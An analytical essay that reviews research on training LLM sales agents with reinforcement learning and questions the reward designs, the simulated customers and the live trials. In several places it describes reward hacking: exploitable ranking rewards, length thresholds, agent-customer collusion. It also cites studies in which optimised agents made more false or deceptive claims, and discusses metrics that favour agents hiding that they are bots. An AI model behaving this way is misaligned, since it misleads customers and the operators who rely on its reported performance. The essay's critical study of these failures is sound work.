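A reward for style may distort an agent's sales strategy if the same model chooses both the style and the strategy. *Decoupling Strategy and Execution in Task-Focused Dialogue via Goal-Oriented Preference Optimization* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between two agents. An "expert" agent chooses up to five skills from a fixed list for the next reply, based on the recent dialogue and the customer's intention and emotion. A "customer service" agent writes the reply and has to use those skills. The method, GOPO, trains each agent with its own reward.

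Xu and colleagues describe a joint reward based on business results, but the formulas they print contain no sale or other final outcome. GPT-4 scores the written reply. The expert's reward measures how closely its skills match a sequence that a teacher model produced beforehand. With $n$ skills in the teacher's sequence, the first has a relevance of $n$, the second $n-1$, and so on down to 1, while any other skill has 0. The expert's score for a sequence of $m$ skills is

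$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{2^{\text{Rel}(p_i)} - 1}{\log_2(i+1)},$$

where $p_i$ is the skill in position $i$. Dividing this by the score of the teacher's own sequence gives the reward.

Suppose the teacher chose to acknowledge a complaint, then ask what the customer needs, then recommend a product. The printed formula gives the following rewards:

| Skills the expert chooses | Reward |
|---|---|
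| The teacher's three skills in order | 1.00 |
| The teacher's three, with the first two swapped | 0.84 |
| Acknowledge the complaint, and nothing else | 0.75 |
| The teacher's three, followed by two irrelevant skills | 1.00 |
| Acknowledge the complaint, five times | 2.20 |

Xu and colleagues treat the teacher's score as the maximum, but the score in the last row is more than twice as high. An expert could therefore earn the most by repeating the teacher's first skill, unless the program forbids repeats, which the paper does not mention. The irrelevant skills in the fourth row also go unpenalized. Even without these loopholes, the agent would learn to agree with a teacher model, and its sales would depend on how good the teacher's choices were.

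The printed training loss for the writer has a similar problem. The term meant to encourage varied wording has the wrong sign, so minimising the loss with a positive weight on that term would make the wording more predictable.

The evaluation also leaves out sales. Its main score gives credit for matching the customer's requirements, delivering information and guiding the customer onwards, and gives more credit when the agent does these early. GOPO beat PPO on this score in all four datasets, by 0.005 to 0.066, where the maximum score is about 1.

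An ablation with a fourteen-billion-parameter model tested the contribution of the expert:

| Version | Score on Mgshop | Score on TmallBrand-A |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, with the expert | 0.948 | 0.851 |
| Trained, without the expert | 0.937 | 0.802 |
| Untrained, with the expert | 0.735 | 0.637 |
| Untrained, without the expert | 0.433 | 0.182 |

Adding an expert helped an untrained model greatly but a trained one much less. Separating the plan from the wording therefore seems useful in itself, perhaps because it makes the model consider its next step before writing. The results provide little evidence about whether the separation prevents crowding out, since neither agent received a reward for a sale that its other rewards could crowd out.

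Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Salesman*, also keep strategy partly separate. At each turn of a live call, their system retrieves a suitable script from a library built from successful conversations. During training, it compares the agent's reply with an expert's reply at the same point. If the expert used $L^*$ tokens and the agent used $L$, the length reward is

$$1 - \left(\frac{|L - L^*|}{L^*}\right)^2.$$

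The target length therefore varies with the expert's reply. A 60-token explanation earns full marks if the expert also used 60 tokens, as does a 20-token statement of the price if the expert used 20. This removes the main fault of a fixed 30-token target. Other rewards cover format, similarity in meaning and reasoning that supports the expert's reply, but none measures the result of the call, so the agent can score perfectly by copying an expert whose approach was about to fail.

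### Customers who react to long replies

A designer can also leave length out of the reward and let it affect the simulated customer instead. If a long speech makes the customer less likely to agree, the agent will learn from the session reward alone to be brief, but only as far as brevity helps.

*IB-RL* contains a customer of this kind. After each reply, the model playing the customer updates scores for willingness, trust and patience, all between 0 and 1. A noticeably long, script-like reply lowers patience by 0.15 and willingness by 0.10. Repeating the same push for three or more turns without new information lowers patience by 0.05, and a brief, natural answer raises it by 0.05. The average customer starts with a patience of 0.54, so three long, script-like replies in a row would lower it to 0.09.

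These rules govern the customers in the final test. The training customers are told to react in keeping with their personality, concerns and patience, but the abridged instructions printed in the paper include no deductions for length or repetition. The training customers may still have learned some impatience from the recorded calls used to fine-tune them. *IB-RL* therefore does not show that customer reactions can replace a length rule in training.

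If a company trained an agent on the test rules, the agent could learn their thresholds. One rule deducts 0.10 from patience when a reply reaches 120 characters, so a reply of 119 would avoid it. An agent could also avoid a penalty by changing its pitch slightly after every second push. A rule hidden inside the simulated customer can influence the agent only through its effect on the sale, but that effect is no more realistic than the customer.

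An agent can exploit a simulated customer's habits even when nobody has written them down. *IB-RL* expresses the resulting loss as a covariance. Let $R$ be the reward for a conversation, and let $\bar{w}$ be how many times likelier that conversation is with the customers the agent will meet later than with the training customer. Then

$$J_{\text{train}} - J_{\text{deploy}} = \text{Cov}(R,\, 1 - \bar{w}).$$

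The loss is positive when the agent earns its reward in conversations that later customers are unlikely to have. Suppose 40 per cent of training calls end in a sale after flattery, 20 per cent end in a sale after an explanation, and the rest fail. If only 10 per cent of calls with later customers end in a sale after flattery, and the share for explanations stays at 20 per cent, the success rate drops from 60 to 30 per cent. The whole loss comes from flattery, for which $\bar{w}$ is 0.25.

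The paper's clearest evidence comes from its negotiation task, in which two agents divide a set of objects and a program can check whether they agreed. A nine-billion-parameter model trained against one fixed partner reached agreement in 89.7 per cent of negotiations with that partner, but in only 59.6 per cent of those with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it had not trained against.

More variety among fixed customers did not solve the problem in the car-sales task. A nine-billion-parameter agent trained against a pool of three models persuaded 64.2 per cent of test customers in at least one of three calls, compared with 84.6 per cent for an agent of the same size trained only against DeepSeek V4 Pro.

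*IB-RL* instead trains the customer alongside the agent and rewards it for behaving realistically, which raised the figure to 89.6 per cent. When the agent and the customer shared one reward rather than having separate ones, the share of test customers persuaded fell to 38.0 per cent, and the agent's rate of false claims rose from 8.5 to 23.9 per cent. The paper attributes this to collusion, in which the two models settle into patterns that raise their shared reward without improving the agent's ability to sell. Separate rewards give the customer less reason to cooperate, but a language model still judges how realistic it is. The customer can therefore learn behaviour that the model rates as realistic but that differs from how real buyers act, and the agent then trains against that behaviour.

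## Whether the measured sale is the business goal

The methods above can keep turn rewards from displacing the session reward, but that helps a company only if the session reward measures something the company wants. In the Meituan sales study, nobody bought anything, and a "sale" is a label that an LLM judge assigns to another model's words.

### Checking the simulated customer

Yang and colleagues give three reasons to trust their simulator. One is that GPT-4.1 rated how well customers' lines fitted their persona and the context, on a scale of 1 to 5. The simulator averaged 4.897 and a human baseline averaged 4.885. Both averages are so close to the maximum that there was little room for a difference to show. The ratings also measure how well each customer fits an assigned description, not how closely it matches a real merchant's behaviour. A simulated sceptic could sound sceptical throughout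 and still give in to arguments that would not persuade a real one.

In a blind test, three senior sales experts read 250 call excerpts and judged whether each customer was human. Half the excerpts came from calls between people and half from calls between the agent and the simulator. Yang and colleagues publish only the verdicts on the real customers. The experts recognised 36 per cent as human, mistook 52 per cent for the simulator and could not decide on the other 12 per cent. Yang and colleagues interpret this confusion as a sign that the simulator has captured how real customers behave.

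That conclusion requires knowing how the experts labelled the simulated customers. If they also labelled 52 per cent of those as simulated, they could not tell the two groups apart. If they labelled 90 per cent as simulated, they often mistook real customers for simulated ones but still recognised most of the simulated ones. If they labelled only 10 per cent as simulated, they could see a difference but confused which group was which. The seller was also a person in one half of the conversations and the agent in the other, so the experts may have been reacting to the seller rather than the customer.

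A trained classifier is a stricter test. *AutoSim* (2026) used one to distinguish simulated users of a search system from real users. The simulated users wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. Given one real and one simulated message, the classifier would rank them correctly 88 per cent of the time, and none of the changes to the simulator's prompt brought this below 85 per cent. Meituan's simulator learned from recorded customers and may do better, and a classifier would be an easy way to check.

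The remaining evidence looks much stronger. Across 50 product categories and customer personas, conversion in the simulator correlated at 0.97 with conversion in real outbound calls. Yang and colleagues conclude that improvements in the simulator are highly likely to carry over to real sales.

### Why agreement across products is not enough

A correlation across categories shows that products that sell easily to real customers also sell easily to simulated ones. But training changes the agent rather than the product, and the simulator can be accurate for every product yet inaccurate for the new agent. The table gives invented conversion rates for two agents.

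| Product | Old agent, simulated | Old agent, real | New agent, simulated | New agent, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 8% | 13% | 6% |
| B | 20% | 18% | 23% | 16% |
| C | 30% | 28% | 33% | 26% |

The new agent's sales rate is 3 points higher than the other agent's in the simulator but 2 points lower with real people. The simulated and real rates still correlate perfectly for each agent, and at 0.95 when the two agents are pooled. This could happen if the new agent had learned a kind of flattery that works on the simulated customer but irritates real people.

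Even if the correlation of 0.97 is accurate, it is too low to resolve the differences between the agents. If real conversion rates have a standard deviation of 10 points across categories, a correlation of 0.97 leaves a typical error of 2.3 points in each category, which is more than DuCA's 1.56-point lead over GRPO. Averaging over 50 categories would shrink random errors, but not an error that the new agent causes in every category.

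Yang and colleagues do not say which agent made the calls behind the correlation. A direct test would compare several agents, including some trained in the simulator, to see whether those that sell more in the simulator also sell more on the phone. The available evidence on comparisons between agents is discouraging. *Sell More, Play Less* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SalesLLM, a sales benchmark with a customer model trained on more than 8,000 sales conversations involving crowdworkers. According to Tannenbaum, models' English scores with two different simulated customers correlate at only 0.24. An agent that ranks high with one customer model may therefore rank only average with another, and at least one of the two rankings must be a poor guide to real sales.

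Researchers can also test the checks themselves. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) starts from known faults, such as excessive helpfulness, and counts a fault as detected if at least one measure falls reliably when the fault is present. Meituan could build a version of its simulated customer that always responds well to flattery, then recalculate the correlation. If the correlation stayed near 0.97, it could not be used to detect the fault that matters most for training.

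### Simulated buyers and real ones

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) offers the closest comparison with real purchases. Chen used 2,790 conversations between a sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, Chen gave a language model the real history and the customer's profile and had it write the customer's next message. A second model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

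The simulated messages were on average 0.40 points too keen for customers who never paid, but only 0.09 points too keen for those who later paid. Real non-buyers resisted in 25.1 per cent of the sampled messages and weighed up the purchase in 21.9 per cent, while their simulated versions resisted in 13.5 per cent and weighed it up in 40.1 per cent. Telling the model that it could be bored or impatient mostly shifted the error to the customers who later paid.

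The simulated non-buyers did not start deciding to buy, so they might not mislead a company that counted only completed purchases. They are more likely to mislead a judge that infers *intent*, because a customer who keeps asking about the price sounds interested. After a sales pitch, simulated customers weighed up the purchase 75 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for real ones, so an agent trained on simulated customers would learn to pitch too often.

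Chen prompted the simulators, whereas Yang and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on recorded samples, so their simulated Meituan customer may give up more realistically. Chen's scale also depends on how a model interprets each message, although the result held when Chen replaced that model with one from another family.

Customer service shows a similar pattern. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators playing customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. People were terser and ruder than the simulators. Of their messages, 29 per cent were short and 15 per cent were polite, compared with 1 per cent and 49 per cent of GPT-4o's.

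The bias can run in either direction. With four models trained to imitate users or human conversation, the agent did worse than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' weakness at following complex instructions. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran retail tasks with people in four countries and found that simulated users overstated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. Changing the model behind the simulated user moved the success rate by up to 9 percentage points, nearly six times DuCA's lead over GRPO.

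All these studies hold the agent fixed. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) came closer to Meituan's situation in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* by training new agents and testing them with real people. They used GRPO to train three-billion-parameter assistants that differed only in the simulated user they trained with. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages. In the final test, 283 people worked on writing tasks with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn.

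| Simulator used in training | Judges' score with that simulator, before and after | Share of choices won against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Model told to play a user | 68.5 → 88.5 | 50.6% |
| Model fine-tuned on real users' messages | 60.9 → 82.5 | 58.1% |

Both assistants gained 20 points or more in simulation, but only one did better with real people, so it is hard to tell from a rising simulator score whether an agent's gain will carry over to real people. Testing each assistant on the other's simulator was more informative. The assistant trained with the role-playing model scored 72.9 with the fine-tuned simulated user, almost 10 points below the assistant trained with that user.

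This is mildly encouraging for Meituan, whose simulator is fine-tuned. But the participants in Suh and colleagues' study wanted help with a text and had no reason to refuse it, while most people who receive a sales call do have one. Suh and colleagues also warn that a simulator has to remain realistic as the assistant's behaviour changes during training. A simulator fine-tuned on calls from human salespeople has no examples of how merchants respond to tactics that no salesperson used.

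The judge itself needs to be validated. Zhang and colleagues also used an LLM judge, together with human raters, to evaluate their AI-Salesman telemarketing system. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) compared a judge's quality scores with actual conversion and found no association between conversion and the score for remembering the conversation's context. It attributes this to the choice of which quality to score, not to errors by the judge. Intent to buy is a better target than general quality, but Yang and colleagues do not report how often their judge is right about individual calls with real merchants.

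### Trials with real customers

Two of the training methods described earlier, REPO at Fliggy and MORE at ByteDance, have been tested live. In Fliggy's trial, success meant that a hotel manager agreed to a price change. Zeng and colleagues used 9,653 conversations to compare REPO with the company's existing system, which chooses replies by classifying what the manager wants.

| Measure | Existing system | REPO |
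|---|---|---|
| Managers who responded after the agent's first line | 46.72% | 58.86% |
| Price requests that ended in agreement | 19.32% | 25.26% |

A success rate of around 25 per cent is comparable to that of Fliggy's human negotiators. The gain is far too large to be chance, but the two rows suggest that most of it came from more managers responding at the start of the call. If managers who said nothing never agreed to a change, and calls covered similar numbers of requests, the old system won agreement on 41 per cent of requests to managers who responded and REPO on 43 per cent. The higher response rate alone would have raised success to about 24.3 per cent, which accounts for 5.0 of the 5.9 points. REPO may still have negotiated better than these figures suggest, since the extra managers who stayed on the line could have been harder to persuade.

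Li and colleagues tested MORE for 14 days against a scripted system that chose between prepared branches. The sales campaign reached 3.1 million users, and 40 per cent of calls connected. A conversion meant that the customer completed a transaction or other action in the app on the day of the call. Conversion rose by a relative 16.53 per cent overall and 30.09 per cent among customers who answered. The gain was 21.50 per cent for people who had left the app partway through an operation and 32.61 per cent for people ByteDance had chosen for their likely interest in buying.

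Neither trial isolates the effect of the reward design. Each replaced an older kind of system with a modern language model, so the model's fluency and training data could account for the gains. Fliggy never tried its DPO, PPO or GRPO versions with hotels, because those versions did not meet its requirements for stability and compliance.

MORE's result shows that dense rewards do not *have to* come at the expense of sales. Its rewards score single replies and contain no term for conversion, yet the agent sold more than the script it replaced. The dense rewards could still have crowded out some sales, because an agent also trained with a reward for sales might have sold more. MORE's rewards were also richer than a 30-token target, since one was for covering the customer's needs, which is plausibly a large part of selling.

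### Sales that would have happened anyway

A second ByteDance experiment shows a problem with using conversion as the measure. The company randomly split a list of customers between human callers and the automated agent, and compared both groups with people who received no call. The agent's conversion rate was about 89 per cent of the human callers' rate, but its gain over making no call was only about 60 per cent of the human callers' gain. It follows that people who received no call converted at roughly 72.5 per cent of the human callers' rate.

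| Group | Conversions, for every 100 by human callers | Gain over no call |
|---|---|---|
| Human callers | 100 | 27.5 |
| Automated agent | 89 | 16.5 |
| No call | 72.5 | 0 |

About four in five of the agent's conversions would therefore have happened without it. A company that looked only at conversion would think the agent was almost as good as a person, when it added a little over half as many conversions as a person did. If the company also decides whom to call, it can raise the conversion rate by calling people who were already about to buy.

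During training, sales to customers who had already decided to buy mostly add noise to the sale reward. In simulated training, some customers could be given a fixed intention to buy and left out of that reward.

Tannenbaum measured the added value directly, since some visitors to the websites in the Javo trial saw no agent. Offering Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 5.1 to 14.9), counting visitors who never opened the chat. This is a better measure of what a company gains, though it comes from the company that sells Javo.

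### After the sale

Same-day conversion also leaves out what happens later. If 5 per cent of the sales made by Meituan's GRPO model ended in a refund, DuCA's higher conversion rate would yield no additional lasting sales if its own refund rate were 11 per cent. MORE's 16.53 per cent gain would disappear if refunds rose from 5 to 18.5 per cent. Some of ByteDance's sales conversations concern loans, and a customer who borrows on the day of the call counts as a success even if they cannot repay. Li and colleagues also followed one group for three days, which is too short to observe repayment, complaints or whether the customer ever answers another call.

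An agent rewarded only for immediate sales can gain by misleading people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to compete for simulated audiences. A 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. This doesn't show that the deception caused the extra sales. Both percentages are relative, so if 10 in 100 pitches were deceptive to begin with, a 14 per cent rise would bring that to 11.4. A simulated buyer never receives the product and cannot discover that the pitch was false, so this kind of training does nothing to discourage false claims.

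*IB-RL* reports a similar result for car-sales agents, with the larger model making false claims at least three times as often after reinforcement learning. Both results come from simulated buyers, and the field evidence is more reassuring. In Tannenbaum's trial, returns, complaints and unsupported product claims stayed within limits set in advance. Tannenbaum also cites a 2025 study by Fang and colleagues in which a chatbot on a large retail platform raised sales by 16.3 per cent without worsening return rates or ratings.

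Javo had protections that a sales reward alone lacks. Its training included 34,000 examples that taught it not to offer discounts or make claims that weren't in the shop's policy or catalogue, and a filter checked prices and policy statements before visitors saw them. Its main measure subtracted refunds and cancellations. The trial therefore shows that a company that guards against deception can increase sales without a noticeable rise in complaints, but it leaves open whether a sales reward is safe by itself.

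Meituan's session reward deducts points for false promises, but a judge applies the deduction during or after a simulated call, before any customer could be disappointed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent could manipulate customers' preferences and advise against replacing human feedback with simulators in the long run.

### Whether the customer knows it is a machine

One of Meituan's measures may favour agents that pass as human. Yang and colleagues report an "identity detection rate", for which lower is better, but never define it. They associate a higher rate with robotic replies, so it is probably the share of calls in which the customer realises or suspects that the caller is a bot. The rate does not appear in the reward formula printed in the paper, so training did not directly reward the agent for hiding what it is. But a company that chose between models by this measure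 would favour those that hide that they are bots, and if the measure works as it seems to, an honest answer to "Am I talking to a robot?" would count against the agent.

Disclosure law can conflict with the goal of keeping people from detecting that an agent is an AI. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. California's bot law prohibits using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase. Neither law governs a call from Meituan to a restaurant in China, but an agent that achieved a low detection rate by not disclosing that it is an AI could not lawfully do the same with customers in the European Union.

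If the agent said it was an AI at the start of every call, the detection rate would be 100 per cent and would no longer measure anything useful. The company could instead ask customers who know they are talking to a machine how natural it sounds. Zeng and colleagues treat Fliggy's response rate as a sign that the agent seems human, so this disclosure might also make the agent look worse on that measure.

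Companies have a commercial reason not to disclose that a sales agent is a bot. Tannenbaum describes a 2019 field experiment by Luo and colleagues on loan renewals, in which undisclosed chatbots sold as well as proficient human workers, but disclosing the bot before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7 per cent. Chatbots were much less familiar then, so the loss may be different with current systems. Javo introduced itself as "an AI shopping assistant" and still increased revenue, but website visitors choose whether to open a chat, unlike people who receive a sales call. Javo's trial had no undisclosed version, so the number of sales lost to disclosure is unknown.
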